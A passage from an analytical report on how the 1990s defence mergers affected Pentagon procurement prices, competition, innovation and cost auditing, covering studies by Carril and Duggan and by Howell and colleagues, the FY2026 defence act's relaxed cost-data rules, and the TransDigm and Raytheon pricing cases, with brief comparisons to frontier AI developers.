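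If the other contracts could have yielded the same 4% as the howitzers, the Pentagon would have given up roughly $145 million on the $3.9 billion. One contract is a poor basis for an estimate, and the true figure may be much lower. But even a quarter of $145 million would be twice the $18 million that auditors had traced by September 1996 to the 1993 memorandum on restructuring costs.

When mergers did produce savings, they seldom reduced Pentagon spending. After Raytheon bought Hughes's defence business, officials considered cutting the budgets of two missile programmes to reflect the expected savings. The Air Force argued that it needed the money for other parts of its programme, the Navy used the savings to budget for more missiles, and the Pentagon cut neither budget. A merger can therefore lower the cost of each missile without reducing total spending on missiles.

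### How concentration changed the terms of purchase

GAO searched for the effects of mergers inside the merged companies. Carril and Duggan searched the Pentagon's purchasing records instead, comparing markets that the mergers had made much more concentrated with markets where they had hardly mattered. They sorted 4.3 million contract records into product categories such as guided missiles, ships and construction, and followed 97 of these markets through every fiscal year from 1985 to 2001. Their basic equation is

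$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta \cdot \mathrm{HHI}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here Y is the outcome of interest in market i and year t, for example the share of dollars that the Pentagon awarded without competition. α accounts for lasting differences between markets, such as those between missiles and office supplies. λ accounts for changes that affect all purchasing in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β measures how much the outcome changes when a market's concentration changes.

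An ordinary regression of uncompeted awards on concentration could easily mislead. If one company finds a much better way to make something, the Pentagon may give it most of the orders without competition. Concentration and uncompeted awards would then rise together although neither had caused the other. A market with many uncompeted awards may also attract new firms, which would lower concentration and bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

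Carril and Duggan therefore used only the change in concentration that they could predict from the four big mergers. For each market, they took the merging companies' average shares over the three years before the merger, squared the sum of those shares, and subtracted the sum of their squares:

$$\Delta \mathrm{HHI}_{\text{predicted}} = \left(\sum_f s_f\right)^2 - \sum_f s_f^2$$

When two companies merge, the predicted rise in concentration is twice the product of their market shares. This rise is included in the data from the year of the merger onward, and the predicted rises from later mergers are added to it. The running total is used as an instrument, meaning a variable that is useful if it shifts concentration but has no other connection with how the Pentagon buys.

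The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta shows where the variation comes from. In the category the Pentagon calls weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.68% of sales and Lockheed had 0.02%, so the formula predicts a rise in the HHI of about 0.0001. In guided missiles, Martin Marietta had 4.86% and Lockheed had 21.62%, so the predicted rise is 0.02. The year after the merger, the HHI had risen by 0.006 in weapons and by 0.04 in guided missiles.

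If two firms that each have 10% of a market merge, the HHI rises by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. Carril and Duggan estimate a β of 3.41 for the share of dollars awarded without competition or after only one bid, so this merger would raise that share by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. For the share awarded through cost-plus contracts, the coefficient is 2.56, which gives a rise of about 5 points from an average of 15%. The table applies their coefficients to the same merger and shows how much the results depend on the method.

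| Effect of a 0.02 rise in the HHI on | Ordinary regression | Estimate using the mergers | 95% range of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars awarded without competition or on a single bid | +0.9 points | +6.8 points | +3.6 to +18.1 points |
| Dollars in cost-plus contracts | +0.5 points | +5.1 points | +1.3 to +12.9 points |
| Total spending in the market | +3% | −9% | −23% to −1% |

Carril and Duggan's result means that markets concentrated by the mergers became less competitive relative to other markets, but competition did not decline across the Pentagon as a whole. Contractors overall won 71% of their contracts competitively in 1990 and 77% in 2000, and the share for the five largest rose from 36% to 51%.

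With fewer possible bidders, competition brings less benefit, so an official may prefer to negotiate directly with one supplier. Or the official may have no choice, because only one company makes the product or is willing to bid. The second case is worse for the buyer, but the data can't separate the two. The shift to cost-plus contracts is easier to interpret as a loss of bargaining strength for the government, since a supplier with few rivals can insist that the government carry the risk of overruns.

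### How far to trust the estimates

The markets where big weapons makers overlapped were unusual, and as budgets fell, the Pentagon may have started to buy missiles and aircraft differently for reasons unrelated to mergers. Carril and Duggan tested for this by treating Lockheed Martin's proposed purchase of Northrop Grumman, which the Justice Department and the Pentagon stopped in 1998, as if it had gone ahead. If weapons markets had been moving away from competition anyway, uncompeted and single-bid awards should also have increased in the markets where those two companies overlapped. A given predicted rise in the HHI went with a clear increase in such awards when the merger was real, but with almost no change (a very slight fall) when it was not.

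The same test is less convincing for contract types. The fictitious merger was still associated with a shift away from fixed-price contracts. This shift was slightly less than half as large as the one after real mergers, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish the two.

Carril and Duggan (2020) report several further checks in *Appendix for “The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement”*. In one, they made 500 random draws of invented mergers between pairs of large contractors that had taken no part in the real ones. The result for competition was as statistically strong as the real one in 4% of the draws, and the same was true for contract types in 7.6%. In another, they allowed each market to continue on its pre-1994 trend, which reduced the effect on competition by about 40% but left it statistically significant.

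The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. The estimates based on mergers are eight to ten times those from the ordinary regression. Carril and Duggan attribute the gap to incomplete data and to new firms entering markets with little competition. Their instrument is only just strong enough by the usual rule of thumb, and it falls short when they allow goods, services and research to vary separately from year to year. It also works better for some mergers than for others. If a merger only adds two companies' shares, a market's HHI should rise by about the predicted amount. In the markets where Northrop and Grumman overlapped, it rose by nine times that amount, so something besides the merger must have been concentrating those markets.

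The finding that mergers reduced competition for contracts therefore looks reliable, but the 7-point figure is a rough central guess. The finding on cost-plus contracts is consistent with reduced competition but has less support.

### Whether the Pentagon paid more

Carril and Duggan found no sign of higher costs in any of the three places they looked, even though less competition and more cost-plus contracts ought to raise costs. The government regards both as risky for taxpayers.

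Carril and Duggan first examined total spending, which fell in the markets that the mergers had concentrated. This is weak evidence about prices because the contract records give dollars but not quantities. If the Pentagon bought half as many missiles at a slightly higher price, spending would fall even though missiles had become more expensive. A 9% fall after one moderate merger is also too large to be plausibly explained by greater efficiency, and probably reflects shrinking orders. Once they allowed for each market's earlier trend, the fall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

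They then counted how often the Pentagon modified or terminated contracts, since renegotiation is expensive. Modifications became less common in concentrated markets, and terminations may have too. Contracts may have run more smoothly, but the decline in modifications may instead be a by-product of the change in contract types, because a cost-plus contract can absorb an overrun with less renegotiation than a fixed-price contract.

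Carril and Duggan's best evidence comes from the largest weapons programmes, those expected to cost more than $480 million for research or $2.79 billion for procurement in 2014 dollars. The Pentagon must report these programmes' costs to Congress, and the reported cost growth is adjusted for changes in the quantity ordered. Carril and Duggan compared 118 programmes run by companies that took part in the big mergers with 76 run by others, such as General Dynamics and Litton. After a merger, a programme's total estimated cost rose by 1% to 2% relative to the comparison group, and its yearly cost growth slowed by about 2 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant.

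A result that is not statistically significant can still be consistent with a large effect. With the fullest set of controls, the margin of error for total cost runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%. The average programme in the sample cost $14 billion, so a 10% increase, which this study could have missed, would add $1.4 billion to the average programme. The results for yearly growth are somewhat more reassuring. They rule out an increase of more than about 2 percentage points in the yearly growth rate, although that rate averaged only 2.5%.

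A more basic problem is that the study can measure a merger's effect on costs only in programmes that already had a contractor before the merger. The measurement requires cost data from both before and after the merger, which only 30 of the 118 programmes have. A company that had already won a fighter contract faced little competition for it, so merging with a rival gave it few new ways to raise the price. The merger is more likely to raise the price of the next fighter, because the two companies would otherwise have bid against each other for it. The study provides very little evidence about such programmes, because they had no costs before the merger to compare with.

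The mergers may also have affected the comparison group. If they weakened competition throughout the industry, General Dynamics and Litton could have raised their prices too, and the two groups would still have moved together. Carril and Duggan acknowledge this but reply that costs did not grow sharply in either group. They also note that a supplier facing less competition might cut back on testing instead of raising its price, and that their data would not capture this.

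Hensel's earlier study of the same kind of cost reports, *Can Industry Consolidation Lead to Greater Efficiencies?* (2010), was more favourable to the mergers. It found that 39% to 44% of weapons systems showed a statistically significant change in total or unit cost after their maker merged, and that falls in unit cost were somewhat more common than rises. Army and Navy systems tended to get cheaper, while Air Force results were mixed. Hensel took this as a sign of greater efficiency. But workers usually get faster as a production run goes on, so unit costs often fall without any merger, and Carril and Duggan criticise the study for not using unmerged companies' programmes as a benchmark. Both studies are evidence against the claim that the mergers caused an immediate jump in the price of weapons already in production.

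### Prices and contract types after 2001

Carril and Duggan's data end four fiscal years after Raytheon completed the last of the big mergers. Weapons programmes often last for decades, so most of the merged companies' sales without competition came after that period.

Officials have since become more worried about prices. In 2015, days after the government approved Lockheed Martin's $9 billion purchase of the helicopter maker Sikorsky, the Pentagon warned against further mergers among the largest contractors. It feared less competition, less innovation and higher costs, according to the trade publication Army Technology. Mullins wrote in 2025 that the Pentagon often could not buy munitions, submarines or aircraft at a reasonable price, and sometimes could not get them at all.

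But these complaints predate the mergers. GAO's *High Risk Series* devoted a volume to overpriced defence contracts in December 1992, seven months before the dinner at the Pentagon. Concentration also varied after the mergers, with the five largest contractors' share of contract dollars falling from 31.3% in 2000 to 23.8% in 2010 and rising to 30.2% in 2016. Present-day prices would be good evidence against the mergers only if someone could show what they would have been with more suppliers, and GAO faced the same difficulty with the TOW missile.

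Later evidence suggests that the move towards cost-plus contracts may have done less damage than critics feared. GAO analysed 21 weapons programmes and found that the type of contract made no difference to how well they kept to their cost and schedule estimates, according to the news site HSToday. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon tends to choose cost-plus contracts for the work that is hardest to predict. A programme can also keep to its estimate and still be overpriced if the estimate was too high.

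The shift also seems to be reversible. Between 2011 and 2019 the Pentagon used cost-type contracts for less than a fifth of its major weapons buying on average, even though it had no more makers of aircraft or missiles than in 1998. From 2010 its guidance encouraged fixed-price contracts under which the two sides share overruns and savings up to a limit. GAO found that this guidance influenced officials' choices, along with the contract type they had used before and their experience with the supplier. It also found that the Pentagon had never assessed whether these contracts improved costs or schedules. A determined buyer can evidently change the terms it offers in a market with few sellers, but it is unclear whether it pays less as a result.

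### Buyer power as an explanation

Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon's buyer power kept the merged companies from raising prices. About 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue comes from the US government, so overcharging on one contract could cost it far more later, and Congress watches the largest programmes closely. This explanation is plausible, but Carril and Duggan inferred it without measuring buyer power, and they call for more research before anyone treats the question as settled.

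Part of that power also depends on having other suppliers, because the Pentagon can threaten to take its next order elsewhere only if another company can fill it. With a single supplier, it can still cancel a programme, buy fewer units or keep old equipment for longer, but these steps hurt the armed forces as well as the supplier. Buyer power may therefore have held prices down in the late 1990s, when three companies still made military aircraft, but it may offer much less protection in a market with one.

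Another explanation fits the same data. GAO showed that merged companies cut their costs. If they also used their stronger position to widen their profit margins by a similar amount, the Pentagon's costs would have stayed level and its share of the savings would have gone to shareholders. That would be disappointing, because the Pentagon had repaid restructuring costs on the understanding that prices would fall. Profit margins could help distinguish the two explanations, but Carril and Duggan's data cover what the Pentagon paid, not suppliers' costs. GAO's findings on the $3.9 billion of fixed-price awards make it likely that companies kept at least some of the savings during the long wait for new pricing rates, but they do not show that margins stayed higher once the new rates were in use.

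The lesson for AI depends on what held prices down. If it was competition and efficiency, the lesson might apply to any industry. If it was the Pentagon's power as a customer, the reassuring result on prices applies only where the supplier depends heavily on government business. A frontier AI developer that sells mainly to businesses and the public has far less reason to fear displeasing the Pentagon than Lockheed Martin does.

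## Effects on innovation and the entry of new suppliers

When the Justice Department moved in 1998 to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, it worried more about lost innovation than about prices. A company with few rivals has less reason to pay for research that might make its own products obsolete, although a bigger company can also afford bigger projects. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025), Howell, Rathje and colleagues found no earlier figures on whether defence contractors had become less innovative, so they compiled some from patents.

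### The patent record

Howell and colleagues started with the eight largest contractors of the past two decades and traced every defence contractor those eight had bought since 1976. This gave them about 225 separate companies in 1976, which had become six by 2019. They counted how many later patents cited each of the companies' patents, then divided that count by the average for all patents in the same technical field and year. A patent with 12 citations scores 1.2 if the average is 10. Without this adjustment, old patents would look better than new ones because they have had longer to collect citations.

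In 1976 the group scored about 15% above average. By 2019 it scored about 15% below, according to the economists' own summary, Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. If citations from within the group are left out, the 2019 score was about 40% below average. The contractors were still citing themselves and each other, in other words, while inventors elsewhere had largely lost interest in their work. (The paper's appendix puts the shortfall at 60%, possibly through confusing a score of 0.6 with a shortfall of 0.6.)

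Patent citations show how useful other inventors find a company's work, which may differ from its usefulness to the armed forces. A better stealth coating, for example, could be very valuable to the Air Force but useless to a car maker. Classified inventions are also missing from public patent data, so a shift towards secret work would lower a contractor's citation score even if its engineers were as good as ever.

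The larger problem with blaming the mergers is that the score was already falling before 1993, when they had not yet happened, so they cannot have caused that part of the decline. The rest might have happened without them too. Attributing it to the mergers would require showing that they made the decline steeper, or finding similar companies that did not merge and did better. Howell and colleagues do neither, and they present the figures as background to a different study.

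Some of their other measures fit the mergers better. The contractors' patenting kept pace with that of other American patent holders until the early 1990s and then fell behind. The share of their patents in fields new to them rose somewhat during the big mergers, as expected when companies acquire each other's expertise. It then dropped, and by 2019 was 60% lower than at firms of similar age and size. That year the largest contractors earned $8 of profit for every dollar they spent on research, compared with $5.50 at other companies in the same industries.

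But defence budgets were also falling in the early 1990s, and a company with a shrinking market may cut research whether or not it merges. General Dynamics halved its research spending while selling divisions to its rivals instead of buying theirs. It also tied its executives' pay to the share price and moved money out of the defence business.

The best evidence that mergers were not the only cause of the decline comes from much smaller companies. Howell and colleagues applied the same citation measure to small businesses that had won Air Force research contracts, and found a similar relative decline since the 1990s. Only small companies can win these contracts, so the winners had not become large through mergers, but they did have the same customer as Lockheed Martin.

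### An experiment with open competitions

The small businesses had won their contracts through Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme on which the Pentagon spent $1.32 billion in 2018, about half of it through the Air Force. A first award pays a company to show that an idea could work, and the company can then apply for a larger award to build a prototype. The Air Force traditionally specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need. A first award in an open competition paid about $50,000 for three months of work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in a specified one.

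The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) found that 34% of the Pentagon's small-business awardees held a patent, against 7% of other small federal research contractors. A gap of 23 percentage points remained after the reviewers allowed for age, size, location and industry. Simply comparing companies that won awards with companies that did not would still be misleading because, as the reviewers warned, the Pentagon may just be good at picking strong companies.

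Howell and colleagues got around this problem by comparing companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity. Three officials score each proposal independently, and the available budget determines how many proposals win. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally good, so the award itself probably explains any later difference between them. The officials could have spoiled the comparison by nudging favourites over the line, but the scores show no bunching there. The main sample consists of 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. In simplified form, their equation is

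$$Y_{iT} = \alpha_T + \beta_1 \mathrm{Award}_{iT} + \beta_2 (\mathrm{Award}_{iT} \times \mathrm{Open}_T) + \text{controls for score and rank} + \varepsilon_{iT}$$

Y is 1 if company i in competition T later achieved the outcome being measured and 0 otherwise. α accounts for differences between competitions, and ε is again the remainder. β₁ is the effect of winning a specified competition, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. When the outcome is a later Pentagon contract, β₁ is −8.6 percentage points and β₂ is 20.0, so winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting a later contract by 11.4 points.

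| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of a specified award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 points | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 points | +11.8 points |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 points | +8.9 points |
| Patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 points | +7.0 points |
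| More than one further award from the programme | 3.1% | +9.3 points | −0.7 points |

Specified awards helped companies win more awards of the same kind but had no other measurable effect on them. The negative figures in that column are too uncertain to conclude that the awards did harm.

Open awards seem to have turned more companies into regular Pentagon suppliers, but it is less certain that the military adopted their technology. Howell and colleagues generously count any later Pentagon contract over $50,000 as a sign of adoption, even if it may be for something else.

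The exact sizes of these effects are also uncertain, though their direction has held up much better. All the open awards in the main sample came from six competitions, and the gap between open and specified awards in later contracts could be anywhere from 1 to 39 points. When Howell and colleagues used all 21,365 proposals submitted since 2003, the effect of an open award on later contracts fell to about 7 points, though the effects on venture capital and patents barely changed. The tendency of specified awards to lead to more awards of the same kind also shrank in this larger sample, to about 3 points, but it appears in data from before the open competitions began. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2022), a brief on an earlier draft, put the effect on venture capital at 5.4 points, less than half the later figure.

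Open competitions helped even companies that had previously applied to specified ones. Among 507 such companies, winning an open award raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. The benefit therefore did not come only from attracting different applicants, although applicants to open competitions were smaller and more likely to be based in Silicon Valley or another venture capital centre. Specified competitions also did more for innovation when their wording left applicants more freedom. Howell and colleagues estimated that freedom by using text analysis to measure how varied the proposals in each competition were. Winning one of the looser competitions raised a company's chance of a patent by about 7 percentage points more than winning one of the tighter ones.

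Their explanation is that an open award lets a company demonstrate a use for its technology that the Air Force had not thought of, and then tell investors that a very large customer is interested. A company that wins a competition for a technology the Air Force specified may end up with a product nobody else wants, so its most promising next step is to apply for another award. Critics call companies that rely on repeated awards "SBIR mills", after the Small Business Innovation Research programme. In the mid-1990s about 35% of the Pentagon's first-stage money went to companies that had won nothing from it in the previous three years, compared with 20% to 25% in the 2010s. The Department of Energy, which describes its topics more broadly, gave about half of its first-stage money to such companies in 2019.

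The Air Force held both kinds of competition in the same years, with the same review process, while the same few large contractors dominated the industry. The number of large contractors therefore cannot explain why only one kind worked. A government can attract new suppliers by changing what it asks for, without changing the structure of the industry.

The experiment does not rule out harm from the mergers, because it did not test how the Pentagon chooses its largest weapons. A company that wins $50,000 for a sensor does not compete with a submarine builder. Howell and colleagues think open competitions work best for modular products with civilian uses and low barriers to entry. Many applications of AI fit that description, but frontier models do not, because training one costs far more than any small-business award could cover. An open competition might bring the Pentagon many new companies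 that build on a few developers' models and leave it just as dependent on those developers.

### Why commercial companies turned away

In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025), the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argued that a "Great Schism" between the arms industry and the rest of American business was a worse result of the 1993 dinner than lost competition. By his figures, companies that specialised in defence received only 6% of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell, and now receive 86%. Chrysler used to make missiles as well as cars, and General Mills, the cereal company, made guidance systems. Sankar blames the split on the Pentagon's position as the only buyer, its detailed requirements and its preference for cost-plus contracts.

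These percentages describe who owned the factories, which can differ from where the technology came from. When General Electric sold its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, the same engineers could go on making the same products under an owner that relied more heavily on defence. Part of the rise from 6% to 86% therefore reflects the mergers themselves.

The third of the four myths Mullins describes is that the dinner caused a break with the commercial sector. She writes that large companies set up defence divisions in the 1950s that ran in parallel with their commercial businesses. Ford Aerospace dates from 1956 and General Motors' defence division from 1959, and they sold their most complex products almost exclusively to the government. A company that made both cars and missiles may therefore have shared less between the two than Sankar supposes. Mullins puts more weight on high barriers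 to entry, military secrecy and the government's loss of skilled buyers.

Sankar's examples do not fit his timeline well. Ford stopped making satellites in 1990, three years before the dinner. The Pentagon's position as sole buyer also cannot by itself explain why commercial companies later left, because it was already the only American buyer of missiles in the 1960s, when many such companies were willing to make them.

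By the 1990s, technology companies could earn more outside defence than they once had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces Silicon Valley's early growth to military money, including the defence contracts of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957. The companies of the 1990s went after consumers instead. Even after the dot-com crash, the founders of social networks and cloud computing businesses were making too much from private customers to bother with the Pentagon. Lauren Dailey, who later bought technology for the Pentagon in Silicon Valley, said her department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. The journalist Sharon Weinberger also thinks money mattered more than ideology (Weinberger and Panter, 2026, *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*). Ideology did sometimes matter. In 2018, Google let a military AI contract lapse after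 thousands of its employees protested.

Procurement rules also discouraged companies from selling to the Pentagon. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, complained in September 2001 that the rules had become so burdensome that many businesses chose not to deal with his department. A law from the Clinton years already required the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own, but Palantir had to sue under that law in 2016 to win a contract with the Army.

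*Giants and the Myth of America's New Defense Consolidation* (Walker, 2025) reports that the number of small businesses supplying the Pentagon fell by 48% between 2010 and 2023. The number supplying the federal government as a whole also fell by 48%, although most federal agencies never urged their suppliers to merge. This also suggests that the trouble went beyond defence mergers.

For software, then, the mergers were probably the least important of the three causes. The companies that later led in cloud computing and AI were not among the firms that merged, and many did not yet exist. Blocking the mergers would not have persuaded Google's engineers to work for the Pentagon. The mergers may have mattered more for aircraft and missiles, because they removed rivals already competing to design the next generation of weapons.

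### SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril

Brookings (2016) described the defence industry as almost closed to companies from outside its traditional base. Three such companies have since become large suppliers. According to Walker, SpaceX was the first new defence company since the Cold War to reach a value of $1 billion, in 2010, and it later broke the launch monopoly that the government had approved in 2006. Sankar credits it with cutting launch costs by 85%. He adds that it developed its rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion, which he takes as proof of what companies can do without cost-plus contracts. The second comparison sets an actual cost against an estimate, so it may overstate the saving, but the gap is so large that there would still be a saving even if the estimate were much too high.

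Palantir started in 2003 and received about $2 million early on from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund. Over the past decade its defence revenue has grown by an average of 50% a year. It now calls itself the first software prime contractor, according to Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024). Sankar's proposals for reform would therefore also help Palantir, his employer.

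Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, was founded in 2017. Howell and colleagues trace its first federal contract to an open Air Force award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. In 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new class of drones, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

These companies show that consolidation did not permanently close the market. But seventeen years passed between the dinner and SpaceX's first billion, and thirty-one before Anduril beat the established aircraft makers to a major order. The newcomers also had two advantages that nobody had in 1993, rising defence budgets and private investors willing to pay for development before the Pentagon had ordered anything. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according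 to the Bulletin.

People with commercial interests in the defence market disagree about whether the newcomers will keep it competitive. Hooper (2025) works for a firm that advises small defence businesses. In *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants*, he argues that the new companies are following the primes' example by using acquisitions to enter one market after another, and that the Pentagon will end up dependent on whichever of them can supply a complete system. Walker, a policy director at Anduril, replies that the three acquisitions Hooper criticises brought in only 151 employees. One of the acquired companies, Blue Force Technologies, helped Anduril win the drone competition. Walker thinks the Pentagon gained a serious aircraft maker and lost nothing.

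Walker is more persuasive on acquisitions. Lockheed and Martin Marietta were among the country's largest contractors and competed in some of the same markets, so their merger made those markets more concentrated. Blue Force had 81 employees and would have struggled to challenge Boeing on its own. Buyers of small companies also tend to come from outside the traditional defence industry. The National Academies found that other companies bought 567 past winners of the Pentagon's small-business awards between 1990 and 2022, and that major defence contractors made only 95 of those purchases.

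He is less convincing when he points out that all the new defence technology companies together receive under 1% of the Pentagon's contract awards. That figure has the same weakness as the primes' share of the whole budget, because a company can receive a tiny share of spending and still be the only one able to run a system that commanders use every day. The Pentagon has made Palantir's AI platform for battlefield awareness and targeting a permanent programme, which will be hard to move to another supplier.

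Walker responds to the danger of lock-in by saying that the Pentagon increasingly asks for open designs, with standard connections that let it replace one company's hardware or software with another's. This could work, but only if the Pentagon insists on such designs and keeps a second supplier capable of taking over. The Air Force did choose two companies for its drones.

The contracts that helped newcomers enter can make this harder. In 2015 the Pentagon set up an office in Silicon Valley, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, which came to rely on "other transaction" agreements. These are exempt from most procurement rules, and Hooper reports that 88% of the unit's agreements have gone to companies from outside the traditional defence industry. Across the Pentagon, the number of such agreements grew from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. Since 2016,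 a company that completes a successful prototype under one of these agreements has been able to go straight into production without another competition. It can also avoid much of the detailed accounting that the Pentagon normally uses to check whether a price is fair.

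## Effects on the government's ability to audit its suppliers

The accounting rules that newcomers can avoid under these agreements are meant for purchases in which the buyer has no competing offers to compare. The Department of Defense reported that it awarded 50.1% of its $420 billion in contract spending competitively in fiscal year 2020, leaving about $210 billion awarded without competition. For major weapons and equipment, the competitive share has usually been between 15% and 40%.

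### How the Pentagon checks a price without competition

A sole supplier knows what its product costs to make, but the official negotiating with it does not. Congress tried to correct this in 1962 with the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires a supplier to hand over certified cost or pricing data. This means all the facts that a careful buyer or seller would expect to affect the price significantly, including quotes from the supplier's own vendors, trends in labour costs, planned changes in production methods and decisions to make or buy components. The facts behind the supplier's forecasts must be accurate, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

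Two Pentagon agencies help the contracting officer use this information to negotiate the price. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), whose auditors examined the merger savings of the 1990s, compares the proposed costs with the supplier's books. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) supervises contracts from day to day, reviews suppliers' accounting and purchasing systems, and advises on whether the proposed hours and materials are plausible. Once the officer and the supplier agree on a price, the supplier certifies that its data were accurate, complete and current on the date of the agreement.

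The certificate lets the Pentagon reopen a price after signing the contract. Suppose a company lists a component at $100 although it already holds an offer for $80. The Pentagon can recover the $20 and the profit added to it, with interest. If the company knowingly hid the cheaper offer, the government can also prosecute it for fraud or sue under the False Claims Act for up to three times the government's loss.

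Contracting officers cannot demand certified data for small contracts, or when competition or regulation sets the price, the Pentagon grants a waiver, or the product counts as commercial. Commercial products are exempt because private customers are supposed to have already tested the price. This is true of office chairs but much less true of an aircraft part with only one maker, because an airline that needs the part has no more choice than the Air Force. Mullins notes that a 1994 law widened the definition of a commercial product and reduced the demands on companies selling such products. Congress was therefore relaxing price checks while mergers were reducing competition.

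### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, relaxed the checks much further.

| Rule | Before the act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value above which suppliers must certify cost data | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Contract value above which the Cost Accounting Standards apply | $2.5 million | $35 million |
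| Threshold for the full set of standards | $50 million | $100 million |
| "Nontraditional" defence contractors | Had to certify cost data above the threshold | Exempt |

The $10 million threshold applies to contracts signed after 30 June 2026. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, changes to older contracts will generally remain subject to the $2.5 million threshold, so both will be in use for years. Below the applicable threshold, a contracting officer must still decide whether a price is fair and may ask for uncertified data.

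The exemption for nontraditional contractors may matter more. It covers not only start-ups but any company that has had no contract in the past year under the Cost Accounting Standards, the government's rules for assigning costs to contracts. In Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), the procurement lawyer Dan Ramish cited a George Mason University estimate that only 7.5% of defence companies fall outside this definition. These include the largest contractors, so they receive far more than 7.5% of the money. But the exempt group is likely to grow. The act also raised the contract size at which the standards apply from $2.5 million to $35 million, and a company with no contract above that size will usually count as nontraditional (Inside Government Contracts, *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds*, 2025). The Pentagon can override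 the exemption in a particular case, but it must then notify Congress, and Ramish expects it to do so rarely.

The act also changed the exception for competitive prices. The law firm Miller Chevalier notes that it replaced a requirement for at least two viable bids with a requirement only for "adequate price competition". A contest with one bidder might now qualify, depending on how the regulations define that phrase. Mergers made single-bid awards more common in the 1990s, so the definition matters most in concentrated markets.

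### A supplier that could decline: TransDigm

TransDigm, founded in 1993, buys companies that make specialised aircraft parts. It considers up to 400 companies a year, rejects most because their products are not specialised enough, and usually buys two or three. Most of its sales come from products that nobody else supplies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) attributes these monopolies to lock-in, in which the supplier that an aircraft's maker first chooses for a part often remains the only source for as long as the aircraft flies.

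The Pentagon's inspector general examined 107 parts bought from TransDigm on 153 contracts between January 2017 and June 2019. Contracting officers had asked for cost data on 26 of the parts and received it for two. They could not insist, because more than 95% of the Pentagon's contracts with TransDigm were below the value at which suppliers must provide certified cost data. Instead, they compared TransDigm's prices with what the Pentagon had paid before. This method can reveal a sudden increase, but not whether the earlier price was already too high.

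TransDigm was more forthcoming with the inspector general, providing cost data for all but one of the 153 contracts. The data showed excess profits of at least $20.8 million. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm* gives the total value of the contracts as $38.3 million, so the Pentagon paid more than twice the roughly $17.5 million its inspector general considered reasonable.

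TransDigm's officials told the inspector general that they charge what customers are willing to pay and have only a general idea of what a single part costs to make. They said the company's net profit margin averaged 15.9% from 2016 to 2020, and that its margins were normal for the aerospace industry. Sales of spare parts also have to recover development costs and make up for thin profits while an aircraft is still in production, so a part's manufacturing cost is an incomplete guide to its fair price. The sample covered contracts worth $200,000 to $250,000 and $600,000 to $750,000, the ranges a congressional committee had asked about. These were just below the values at which stricter rules applied for at least part of the period, so the results may exaggerate the excess in TransDigm's sales as a whole. But none of these objections justifies making contracting officers negotiate without seeing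 the costs.

It was also the second such finding. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) had identified $16.1 million in excess profit on contracts worth $29.7 million, and the company refunded the excess. At a U.S. House hearing in January 2022, the committee's chair complained that TransDigm had repaid the money without changing its behaviour. After the second audit, the inspector general again recommended asking for a voluntary refund. The Pentagon had already proposed a law requiring suppliers to provide uncertified cost data on request, but Congress left it out of the 2021 defence act. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) testified to Congress that the problem was not limited to TransDigm.

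The Pentagon's buyer power offered little protection here. Of the 19 TransDigm businesses in the 2021 audit, 13 made about a tenth or less of their sales directly to the Pentagon. They could refuse its requests without risking much revenue, and it had no other supplier to turn to. The new $10 million threshold will make little difference to contracts like those in the audit, which averaged about $250,000 and were mostly exempt already. It will mainly weaken checks on contracts worth between $2.5 million and $10 million.

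### A false certificate: Raytheon

Raytheon, the only maker of the Patriot air defence system, had to certify its cost data, and its employees certified data they knew to be false. The company admitted this in an agreement with prosecutors published by the Justice Department (2024). Around 2011 the Army agreed to pay Raytheon $679.8 million for four Patriot units for a foreign customer, a price that included a profit of roughly 15%. For three more units, Raytheon proposed to reuse the cost data from the first contract with small adjustments.

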